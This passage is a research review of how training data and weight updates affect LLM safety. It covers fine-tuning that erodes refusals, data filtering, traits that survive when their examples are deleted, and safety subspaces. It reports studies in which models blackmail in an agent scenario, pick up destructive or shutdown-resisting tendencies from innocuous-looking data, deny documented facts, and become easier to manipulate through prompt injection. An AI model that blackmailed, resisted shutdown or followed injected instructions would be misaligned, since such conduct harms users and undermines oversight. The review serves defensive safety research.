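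Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples damaged general capability so much that a developer would have noticed, with the model's MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. The last row is more worrying, because the ASR rose by nearly 39 points while MMLU fell by only 3 and BoolQ improved. A developer would have had little warning from those two general tests. However, training on 50 safety examples was enough to restore refusals after 5,000 task examples.

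### When safety data resembles the later task

How long safety lasts also depends on the safety data used in training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B to chat on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They compared three sets of safety examples: those most similar to a planned later task, as measured by the model's internal representations, those least similar, and a random selection. They then fine-tuned the models on the later task, using two harmless datasets and two designed to weaken safety.

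Models whose safety data resembled the later task were easier to break, by up to 10 percentage points but usually by less. Hsiung and colleagues argue that this happens because safety training on a narrow range of examples is fragile when later training covers the same range. For example, if a model has mostly learned to refuse requests for harmful lists, training it on thousands of helpful answers to requests for harmless lists could undo much of that learning.

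This makes it hard to build one safety dataset that survives every kind of later training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could compare each customer's data with the safety data behind several models, and start from the model whose safety data overlaps least. Hsiung and colleagues also recommend keeping safety data confidential, so that attackers can't look for similar examples. But then ordinary users of open models couldn't mix that data into their own training.

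### Can a general filter do the same job?

Filtering for harmful content is still useful for removing openly dangerous examples, but it is a poor substitute for estimating each example's effect on safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes that harmless examples that weaken safety can pass through toxicity detectors. Zhang and colleagues used one such detector, Llama Guard, to pick the 1,000 Dolly examples it rated least likely to be unsafe. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on those examples gave an ASR of 55% on DirectHarm4, compared with 22% for 1,000 random examples and 3% for DataShield's selection. On Alpaca, Llama Guard's selection gave a lower ASR than the random one (19% compared with 26%), but DataShield's was again far better.

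Reddy and colleagues' judge worked better when it removed less data. The table shows GCG's attack success rate (ASR) against Llama 3.2 1B after each filter removed different amounts of data.

| Share removed | Judge | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The two filters performed about equally well when removing up to 10% of the data. At 20%, the judge had probably run out of suspicious examples. It removed between 15.4% and 15.6% of each of three maths datasets, and almost the same share of several coding and science datasets. Reddy and colleagues broke ties between equally rated examples at random, so these uniform rates suggest that the judge rated nearly all of this data as completely safe. If so, it found something wrong with only about 5% of Tülu 3, and much of its 20%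 cut was random. Comparing each filter's best result is fairest, and it puts the gradient filter ahead by 4.7 points instead of 8.7.

A simple rule about format wouldn't solve the problem either, because the risky examples differ between studies. He and colleagues found that lists and maths were risky, while Zhang and colleagues found that long, open-ended answers were. Reddy and colleagues' filter tended to select simple coding tasks, arithmetic told as a story, and solutions in which a Python program crashed. Reddy and colleagues stress that their results are only correlations, since they didn't retrain models without each kind of example. Filters aimed at one named behaviour can also fail, because a model can learn the behaviour from examples that don't show it.

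Filtering for quality misses something else. He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on three sets of 100 worked problems from GSM8K.

| GSM8K examples | Maths accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar to unsafe answers | 21.0% | 53% |
| Random | 21.0% | 41% |
| Least similar to unsafe answers | 19.2% | 19% |

The accuracy scores are too close to distinguish on a test of 500 questions. The ASRs varied considerably between runs, but the gap between the first and last sets is large. All three sets contain the same kind of carefully written solutions, so a quality filter would be unlikely to separate them. A developer who chose by maths accuracy could easily have picked the set that damaged safety most.

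## Why can a behaviour survive the removal of its examples?

Filtering supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data makes most sense if SFT largely determines how safe a model is, as it seems to for Google's Gemini models. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026), researchers applied Google's usual SFT to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They compared these with the production models, which also go through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored much the same on tests of unsafe answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating on a coding task, and on 50,000 anonymised user prompts.

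The team doesn't extend the claim to other model families and expects it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They also credit pretraining and SFT together, because the comparison has no scores for the models before SFT. One reader objected that Google's later safety training may be weak. The results can't rule this out, since a stage that changes little in one company's models might change a lot with better data.

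*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for the objection. It tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed on topics such as immigration and abortion. SFT on real chatbot conversations raised one Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of the change came in the first tenth of training. Preference training on UltraFeedback then changed opinions less, by at most 13 points with direct preference optimization (DPO) and 27 with another method, SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the smaller changes to the data, because the chosen and rejected answers usually expressed similar values. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference training could change the models' opinions. The study measured political opinions rather than refusals, but the same could be true of safety.

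### Safety across Olmo 3's training stages

Olmo 3 allows a more direct check because the Allen Institute released a checkpoint from each training stage. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on two sets of harmful requests and used another model to judge whether each answer was unsafe.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
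|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Chat, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Chat, after all stages | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Thinking, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Thinking, after all stages | 7.6% | 15.3% |

As with Gemini, the models were already much safer after SFT than before it. Unsafe answers then became more common after DPO in both the chat and thinking models, and reinforcement learning later reduced them on SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the finished chat model gave unsafe answers twice as often as it had after SFT. The difference was 5 points, and the margin of error on the test's 1,200 prompts is about 2 points.

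The direction of the change after DPO depends on the test. Ettinger and colleagues' own safety scores for the same models rose slightly at that stage. Latif and colleagues also used only one automated judge and one answer per prompt.

Reinforcement learning can have a large effect when no SFT comes before it. The Allen Institute released several models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on instruction following gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, and the model trained on general prompts did so 55.7% of the time. The Gemini result therefore seems to depend on what Google's later training stages contain, and isn't a general rule about reinforcement learning.

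### Three traits and where they might come from

If a bad trait appears during SFT, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it and train again. In a follow-up post, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026), the Google DeepMind team report that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits that Gemini has after SFT:

- Negative emotion. The researchers repeatedly tell the model that it is wrong, and an automated rater scores the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
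- Date confusion. The model summarises documents dated 2026, and the rater looks for doubts that it really is 2026. The test has 800 prompts.
- Blackmail. The model works as an email agent in a contrived office scenario and could use an executive's affair as leverage. The score is the share of runs in which it does.

The team considered several reasons why such traits might survive filtering. The rater could miss very mild examples, and the model could generalise from those. The prompts might not cover the test situation, leaving the model to fall back on habits from pretraining, or they might encourage the trait. Pretraining could also have fixed the trait so firmly that no choice of SFT data would remove it.

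Another possibility is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's answers that have no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers sometimes shows a preference for cats too.

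Finally, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If the remaining SFT answers still fit a character that would resort to blackmail, deleting the examples of blackmail may not change which character the model plays.

### Swapping the answers

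To narrow these down, the team changed only which model answered the prompts. They drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and prepared four sets of answers. One was the original set, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained a copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the student learned from the original Olmo answers. Kimi's and GLM's answers differed from Gemini's in a similar way, so the result isn't specific to the Olmo data. The student and the prompts were the same each time, so neither pretraining nor the choice of prompts can explain the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team used Olmo's prompts instead of Google's, and it hardly depended on which model answered them.

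Next, the team looked for small groups of prompts that mattered most. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they selected the 540 where either answer involved role-play. They then tried four combinations for each group:

| Answers on the selected prompts | Answers on the other prompts | Does the trait appear? |
|---|---|---|
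| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | No |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |

The last two rows show the central result. Replacing 5 to 7% of a full set of Gemini answers removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A developer who tried only deletion would have concluded that those prompts were unrelated to the trait.

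The evidence is cleaner for date confusion than for blackmail. The team tried the same swaps on other groups of prompts, including those with refusals and those where an answer mentioned being in a simulation. None of these swaps affected date confusion more than expected, but almost all affected blackmail. In one run, Gemini's answers to just 89 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety dataset, increased blackmail when all the other answers were Olmo's. The team had chosen prompts where at least one of the two models refused, so answers that look like ordinary safety data may have made the trained model behave worse in a different situation.

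The blackmail score also depends on ability, because a model has to notice the opportunity before it can take it. The finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity. Gemini 3 Flash noticed it slightly less often after training on Olmo's answers, but even when it noticed, it blackmailed less often than the other versions. Lower ability therefore can't explain the whole effect.

### Why replacement works better than deletion

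Deleting an answer leaves the student model with no example of what to do on that kind of prompt, so it generalises from the remaining answers. If the same teacher wrote those, the student may still end up close to the teacher's behaviour. Replacing the answer instead gives the student a different behaviour to imitate on that kind of prompt.

An invented calculation shows how small influences could produce all four results. Suppose that every answer nudges the model towards either doubting or accepting the date in a document. Each Gemini answer that mentions a date adds 0.05 towards doubt, and each of its other answers adds only 0.001. Olmo's answers add the same amounts towards acceptance. The total gives the logarithm of the odds that the model will doubt the date:

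$$\log\frac{P(\text{doubt})}{P(\text{accept})} = 0.05\,(G_d - O_d) + 0.001\,(G_r - O_r)$$

Here $G_d$ and $O_d$ are the counts of date prompts with Gemini and Olmo answers, and $G_r$ and $O_r$ are the same counts for the rest of the 10,000.

| Date prompts (734) | Other prompts (9,266) | Log-odds of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 36.7 + 9.3 = 46.0 |
| Deleted | Gemini | 9.3 |
| Olmo | Gemini | −36.7 + 9.3 = −27.4 |
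| Gemini | Olmo | 36.7 − 9.3 = 27.4 |
| Deleted | Olmo | −9.3 |

Deleting the date prompts removes most of the total, but what remains still favours doubt by more than 10,000 to 1. If the prompts are kept and their answers replaced, the total counts against doubt instead.

When the team trained on random mixtures of the two sets of answers, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, whereas this calculation predicts an almost immediate switch from acceptance to doubt when that share passes half. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers, and its results were noisier.

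The calculation also doesn't show what the small nudges are. They could be faint signs of the trait that the rater missed, or features of a persona that usually has the trait. The team doesn't know which, and hasn't identified which of the remaining examples preserve the trait.

### Doubts about subliminal learning

The team has two reasons to doubt that simple subliminal learning is responsible. First, subliminal learning normally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model, as *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) notes in reviewing earlier work, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different weights. Second, the student showed less date confusion than its teacher but more blackmail, so it didn't simply copy the teacher's level of each trait.

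That doesn't rule out every kind of hidden signal. The same review describes phantom transfer, in which a teacher model secretly instructed to like or dislike something passes on that attitude through ordinary-looking answers. The effect works between model families and survives even when researchers paraphrase the whole dataset.

Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, repeated the blackmail experiment with openly available models from different companies. The teacher was Google's Gemma 4 31B, which used blackmail in nearly every run, and the student was NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super. The teacher answered 20,000 Olmo prompts.

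| Training of Nemotron | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| 844 role-play prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| The same 844 prompts answered by Qwen | 8.7% |

The difference between deletion and replacement therefore isn't specific to Gemini. But the trait doesn't always transfer. Qwen's 9-billion-parameter base model was trained on Gemma's answers in the same way and almost never tried blackmail. The same was true of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, though it often couldn't follow the scenario.

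Conmy also tested one version of the persona explanation. Gemma tends to express negative emotion, and a Qwen model trained on its answers picked up some of that tendency. Perhaps the Qwen model identified as Gemma and drew on what pretraining text says about Google's models. To test this, Conmy deleted every answer containing words such as "Google", "Gemma" or "DeepMind" and repeated the training. The Qwen model no longer identified as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion.

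This rules out mistaken identity in that case, but answers could still evoke a type of character without naming it. In the DeepMind experiments, the three traits responded differently to the same changes, so a single "Gemini-like" persona can't easily explain them all. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* expresses confidence that the idea explains an important part of assistants' behaviour, but less confidence that it is a complete account.

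### When deletion does work

Filtering can work very well when a limited set of examples teaches something that the rest of the data doesn't. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. A model trained on the mix gave broadly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time, an example of emergent misalignment. They then used several methods to pick 6,000 examples for removal. A language-model judge found 5,837 of the risky ones, and removing all 6,000 of its picks cut the rate to zero. Removing 6,000 random examples cut it only to 13.9%.

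The same methods did poorly on realistic data. Rosser and Lee trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter midtrained model on about 25,000 of its SFT examples, using LoRA to save computation, and studied seven behaviours that became more common. These included giving both sides of an argument, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour generally reduced it no more than removing a random 10%, whether they chose the examples using a judge, the model's activations or gradients. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing examples did not eliminate the habit.

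Many of the behaviours also appeared when Rosser and Lee trained the model on coding problems alone. They suspect that midtraining had already taught the model to act as several kinds of assistant, and that almost any SFT data brings those out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from the model before midtraining, as their explanation would predict.

Refusal was the one clear exception. It didn't increase after training on code alone, and removing the examples most closely linked to it made the model refuse less. When Rosser and Lee added those examples to the coding data, refusals returned. Careless filtering is therefore riskier for safety than for the other behaviours they studied, because deleting refusal examples can remove a protection, while deleting examples of an unwanted habit may not remove the habit. Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter, for instance, discarded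 many of Tülu 3's safety examples.

The cause of a harmful behaviour is easier to find in preference data, where a pair can reward the behaviour directly. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) traces a problem in Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but it often complied after DPO.

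Like DataShield, Goodfire's method uses the difference between the model's activations for compliant answers and for refusals. The researchers searched the 378,000 preference pairs for ones where the chosen and rejected answers differed in that direction. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful answers |
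|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap chosen and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all answers from the four worst of 20 source models | 84% |

Deleting the pairs worked here, and it didn't hurt scores for mathematics, instruction following or over-refusal. Swapping their labels helped more, as Kim and colleagues also found with SafeDPO, but it slightly lowered the GSM8K score. Similar pairs may also explain why Olmo 3 became less safe after DPO, though Goodfire studied only the earlier model.

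### Choosing data that doesn't show the trait

A safety trait can come from general data that never displays it. In Conmy's experiment on Chinese censorship, the teacher was a Qwen model that often denied documented facts about subjects such as Tiananmen Square. A classifier found only 4 China-related examples among the teacher's 20,000 answers to Olmo prompts, and Conmy deleted them. A Llama model trained on the rest denied about 35% of the facts in the test, up from about 1% before training. Later work by other researchers may trace this to more general political content, but filtering out the topic of China did not prevent it.

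The rate of denials did fall, to about 5%, when Conmy mixed in 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model. It rose to 48% when the same questions came with Qwen's answers.

A developer who uses another model to write training data should therefore test that model's behaviour, even if the data covers only mathematics and code. If the model has an unwanted trait, a different model can answer the prompts most closely related to that trait. This could weaken the trained model's reasoning, since Lee and colleagues found that training on another model's answers can seriously damage it. The DeepMind and Conmy experiments don't measure general capability, so it is unknown how much replacing a few percent of the answers would reduce it.

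Judging whether a filter has worked also requires repeated training runs. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) trained student models on the work of an agent that preferred destructive actions, after removing the visible signs of that preference. An additional language-model filter removed only one of the 1,200 remaining examples. In one pair of runs, the rate of destructive behaviour rose from 8.8% to 27.8% after this filtering, which the paper treats as a sign of how much chance affects training. The DeepMind post describes one run for each mixture, so its smaller differences, especially for blackmail, may not be reliable.

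Reading the data more carefully is unlikely to be enough. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, 2026) used automated search to build 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 datasets predicted a side effect correctly 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets whose side effects were hard to predict, so these figures don't show how often ordinary data has such effects.

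Anthropic found that a business-skills dataset had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* (2026) reports that the company left the whole training component out of the next version, including its training in resisting adversarial agents. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a review of the new model's safety documentation, describes the model as clearly more honest but somewhat easier to manipulate through prompt injection, which hides instructions in the material an agent reads. The review suggests that removing the component probably caused this increased vulnerability.

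## Is safety stored apart from general ability in the model?

One training set can change several behaviours at once, because they all depend on the same weights. If safety depended on directions in the weights that other skills didn't use, developers could train it there without lowering other scores. They could also block changes along those directions when a customer fine-tuned the model. Mou and colleagues argue that LoRA comes close to training safety separately in this way, which would explain why their LoRA training on refusals alone hardly lowered general scores. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for directions specific to safety and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

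### Updates, directions and overlap

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. A matrix $W$ turns a list of numbers $x$, which represents the text so far, into a new list $Wx$. Training changes the original matrix $W_0$ into $W$, and the difference, $\Delta W = W - W_0$, is called the update.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into simple parts:

$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

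Each part measures how far the input points along the direction $v_i$, multiplies the result by the strength $s_i$, and adds that amount to the output along the direction $u_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The parts with the largest $s_i$ are the matrix's main directions. All the combinations of a few directions form a subspace.

Suppose a tiny layer multiplies its first input by 5, its second by 2 and its third by 0.1. Its input directions are the three axes, and the first two are the main ones. Safety training then adds one part with strength 1 and input direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). For the ordinary input (1, 0, 0), the output changes by 0.6. If the new direction were (0, 0, 1), the output for that input wouldn't change.

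To compare two subspaces, Ponkshe and colleagues take $k$ directions $a_i$ from one and $m$ directions $b_j$ from the other, and calculate

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{\min(k,m)}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(a_i\cdot b_j)^2$$

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are at right angles and 1 if they coincide or one contains the other. In a space with $d$ dimensions, random subspaces have an average overlap of $\max(k,m)/d$. In the tiny layer, the overlap between the first two axes and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 0.36, which is below the chance level of 2/3. Many layers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model have 4,096 inputs, so two random sets of 16 directions have an expected overlap of 16/4,096, or about 0.004. Small subspaces in a large space are nearly always close to right angles, whatever they represent.

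### How Mou and colleagues explain LoRA's results

After training, a layer's output is $W_0x + \Delta W x$. If the input $x$ lies entirely within the main directions of $W_0$, and the update's input directions are at right angles to those, then $\Delta W x$ is zero and the layer's output stays the same.

To test this, Mou and colleagues took the eight strongest input directions of $W_0$ and of $\Delta W$ in each matrix and recorded the largest cosine between a direction from $W_0$ and one from $\Delta W$. A cosine of 0 means the directions are at right angles, and 1 means they are identical. In the five matrices with the highest values, the cosine was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for full training.

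LoRA's updates were larger than those from full training in most layers, so LoRA didn't preserve general ability simply by changing the weights less. Mou and colleagues also measured how far training moved the model's activations on 400 benign and jailbreak prompts. With SFT, LoRA moved the activations less than full training on benign prompts but more on jailbreaks. These measurements are better evidence than the cosines because they come from real inputs.

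In one comparison of LoRA updates for safety, finance and code, the safety update lowered general scores the least and was the least similar to the original weights.

### Why low similarity proves little

LoRA's cosines are close to what chance would produce. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, but Mou and colleagues searched 64 cosines in each of roughly 200 matrices, and the largest of that many random cosines would be about 0.06. The values above 0.4 from full training are more surprising because they are far above that level.

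The comparison also covers only eight of the thousands of input directions in each matrix. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a direction can have a low cosine with every member of a set that spans the whole space. For example, a direction with equal components along all 4,096 input directions has a cosine of 0.016 with each, yet lies entirely within the space they span. The argument about $W_0x + \Delta W x$ therefore applies only to the part of an input that lies along the eight main directions.

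Shuttleworth and colleagues also found that LoRA adds strong new directions, which they call "intruder dimensions", when the training data has nothing to do with safety. These appeared in Llama models trained with LoRA on maths, code and ordinary instructions. Full fine-tuning almost never produced them and mostly made small changes to existing directions. So the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning probably comes from LoRA itself.

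These nearly orthogonal directions also caused forgetting. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This removed a third of the forgetting, measured by how well the model predicted pretraining text, and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Being nearly orthogonal to the old directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a new direction will leave old abilities intact.

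The comparison with finance and code is more convincing because all three updates used LoRA. It suggests that training on refusals disturbs existing directions less than training on finance or code does. But this may only be because learning to refuse requires a narrower change than learning to write programs.

### Four searches for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues studied five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used the main directions of the alignment update, which is the difference between a developer's chat model and its base model, as their first candidate for a safety subspace. Because alignment teaches much more than safety, they also trained some base models only on safe answers from BeaverTails and used the resulting update as a second candidate.

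The researchers fully fine-tuned the chat models on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the candidate subspace. As a control, they kept the same number of directions chosen at random from the same alignment update. The table shows results when a quarter of the directions were kept. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Maths accuracy: before / random quarter / top quarter / full update | Harmfulness: before / random quarter / top quarter / full update |
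|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% / 16% / 21% / 36% | 2.80 / 3.11 / 3.29 / 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% / 50% / 53% / 61% | 1.55 / 1.66 / 1.80 / 2.09 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% / 23% / 24% / 30% | 1.74 / 1.91 / 2.34 / 3.41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% / 75% / 74% / 81% | 1.30 / 1.44 / 1.56 / 2.12 |

In the two smallest models, the top directions strengthened both useful and harmful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and aren't specific to safety. The 7-billion-parameter models fit that conclusion less well. Their top directions clearly strengthened harmful learning, but maths accuracy was only a point above or below the control's. These results don't rule out that the top directions matter more for safety than for maths in larger models.

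**Removing the candidate directions.** They then trained on a mix of 80% maths and 20% harmful answers and removed the part of the update in the candidate subspace. Maths accuracy and harmfulness fell together. If that part had carried the harm separately, removing it should have preserved most of the maths accuracy. Removing the top directions reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random ones, but it hurt maths more.

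Two checks on the smaller Qwen models make other explanations less likely. MMLU scores stayed within about a point, so the models hadn't become incoherent, and the models refused only 3% to 6% of harmless XSTest prompts. Ponkshe and colleagues also tested ten layers of one model separately and found none that separated safety from maths.

A safety subspace might still exist outside the candidate directions, and comparing the updates directly is a way to look for it. If it exists, alignment and harmful training should both change it, in opposite ways. Their updates should then overlap strongly, because the overlap formula squares each product and so counts opposite directions as identical. All the updates overlapped more than chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped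 most.

Part of that result could come from the starting point, since the maths and harmful training both began from the same chat model, while alignment began from the base model. The starting point can't explain the result for the models trained only on safe answers, where the safety update overlapped most with the later maths update.

Finally, they compared the main directions of the models' activations on maths problems and on two collections of harmful prompts. The directions for the two harmful collections didn't always overlap more with each other than with those for maths.

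This experiment is the weakest of the four because a model's main activation directions may reflect features common to all text, and harmful prompts could still differ from harmless ones along a minor direction. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that other researchers have found single directions that control refusal in a given model. DataShield's compliance direction, which separates compliant answers from refusals, is similar. Ponkshe and colleagues object to the stronger claim that such directions affect only safety and stay in place when training changes the weights.

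### Unused is not the same as reserved

The two papers reach opposite-sounding conclusions about different things.

| | Mou and colleagues | Ponkshe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | A new safety update with the weights it changes | An alignment or safety update with later maths and harmful updates |
| Main training method | LoRA, compared with full training | Full training |
| Directions | 8 per matrix, on the input side | From 1% to 99% of those available, on the output side |
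| What the result supports | LoRA can add refusals with little disturbance to old skills | The main directions of alignment also serve other learning |

Both can be right. In the tiny layer, a safety update along the third axis leaves the outputs for the first two axes unchanged. Later training on poetry may also use the third axis, because changes there barely disturb the original skills. It would then change the safety behaviour, although neither update affected those skills. Mou and colleagues' results suggest that safety training can use directions that general ability depends on little. To show that those directions are reserved for safety, they would have to show that unrelated training doesn't use them.

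### Forcing the updates apart

Developers can also impose separation during training. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run about 1,000 common-sense, maths and coding examples through the model and record the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then restrict reinforcement learning for safety to updates that satisfy

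$$\Delta W K \approx 0$$

so the layer's outputs on those examples hardly change. Unlike Mou and colleagues' cosines, this condition uses the inputs that general tasks produce.

Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while its scores stayed at 71.7% on MMLU and about 75% on MATH. Llama 3 8B also became much safer, but its AlpacaEval score fell by 3 points. None of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison tests over-refusal.

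When Niu and colleagues increased the general sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, general scores improved and safety worsened. If safety depended on directions that general tasks never used, protecting more general inputs should not have reduced safety. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a similar method and warns that its guarantee covers only small steps and the chosen reference losses, not every general skill.

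Other methods try to protect existing safety from later training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested SaLoRA, which keeps LoRA updates away from an estimated safety subspace. After harmless fine-tuning with SaLoRA, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests, compared with 95% after ordinary LoRA. But when 5% of the training examples were openly harmful, attacks still succeeded 84% of the time on the Llama model and 88% on a Qwen model, compared with 94% to 96% after ordinary LoRA. *CSULoRA* (2026), which derives its safety subspace from the difference between a chat model and its base, notes that this subspace may mix safety with other learning. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) treats the two as entangled in the original weights and tries to separate them by rewriting the weights in a different form.

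### Updates that start apart and drift together

An update can begin at right angles to the directions that matter for safety and still reach them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, describe the path of the weights early in fine-tuning as

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the starting point, $t$ is training time, $g$ is the gradient of the task loss, and $\nabla g$ measures how that gradient changes as the weights move. The first term moves the weights in a straight line, and the second bends their path. If the path bends towards safety-sensitive directions, movement along them grows with $t^2$. The damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with $t^4$. Doubling the length of a short training run would therefore multiply the damage by 16.

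Springer and colleagues prove this assuming that such a bend exists, but they don't measure the bend in real models because doing so would take too much computation. They did find that safe answers depend strongly on a few directions. This is compatible with Ponkshe and colleagues' results, since other skills may depend on the same directions.

### What a data curator can learn from weights

Springer and colleagues write that better data curation can't fix the fragility of alignment, but in their experiments, how much fine-tuning damaged alignment depended heavily on the dataset. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets, including maths problems, dialogue summaries and bad medical advice, and scored how far each update moved the weights along safety-sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did little,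 but it missed 100 risky Alpaca examples chosen by He and colleagues' gradient method. The score didn't clearly work with LoRA.

The score also requires the finished update, so a curator has to train on a dataset before scoring it. By then, the curator can easily run an ordinary safety test. Geometry could still help explain a bad result or flag damage that the test prompts miss.

The choice of safety examples also affects which weights appear to matter for safety. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, used ten safety datasets to locate "safety regions" with several published methods. They measured overlap by dividing the number of weights in all ten regions by the number in at least one, so identical regions score 1. They then repeated the measurement after removing weights that were also important for general prompts.

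| Method | Unit selected | Model | Overlap of ten regions | After removing general weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | Llama 2 7B | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 |
| Wanda | Single weights | Llama 2 7B | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| NLSR | LoRA weights | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |

Li and colleagues conclude that these methods don't find a stable safety region. That is true if "stable" means identical for every dataset, but the regions do overlap. SNIP's regions, each with 1% of the weights, had an overlap of 0.29, whereas ten random regions of that size would have almost nothing in common. The regions seem to share a core set of weights, and much of that core also serves general tasks.

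Agreement between similar datasets can make a region look more stable than it is. Nine of the ten datasets came from the same source. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, adding the last of those nine reduced the overlap by only 3.3%, but adding the dataset from a different source last reduced it by 23.7%. A developer who wants to freeze "the safety weights" should locate them with examples from several sources and kinds of harm, then test the protection on kinds of harm missing from those examples.

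Methods that protect general ability need well-chosen data too. Niu and colleagues never train on their general examples, but those examples determine which skills the method protects. A mix of common sense, maths and code preserved general scores better than any of the three alone.

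## Should safety data enter during pretraining?

Most of the safety training described so far starts with a finished base model, whose weights already serve many other skills. A developer could also change the pretraining text itself, in three quite different ways:

- remove dangerous knowledge, such as papers on making a virus spread more easily
- remove text about badly behaved AI, such as stories about robots that turn on their makers
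- add text about AI systems that behave well, such as an article about one that reports a security hole instead of exploiting it

Removing knowledge limits what a model can do. Changing the text about AI aims to alter what a model tends to do.

### Does writing about AI change how AI behaves?

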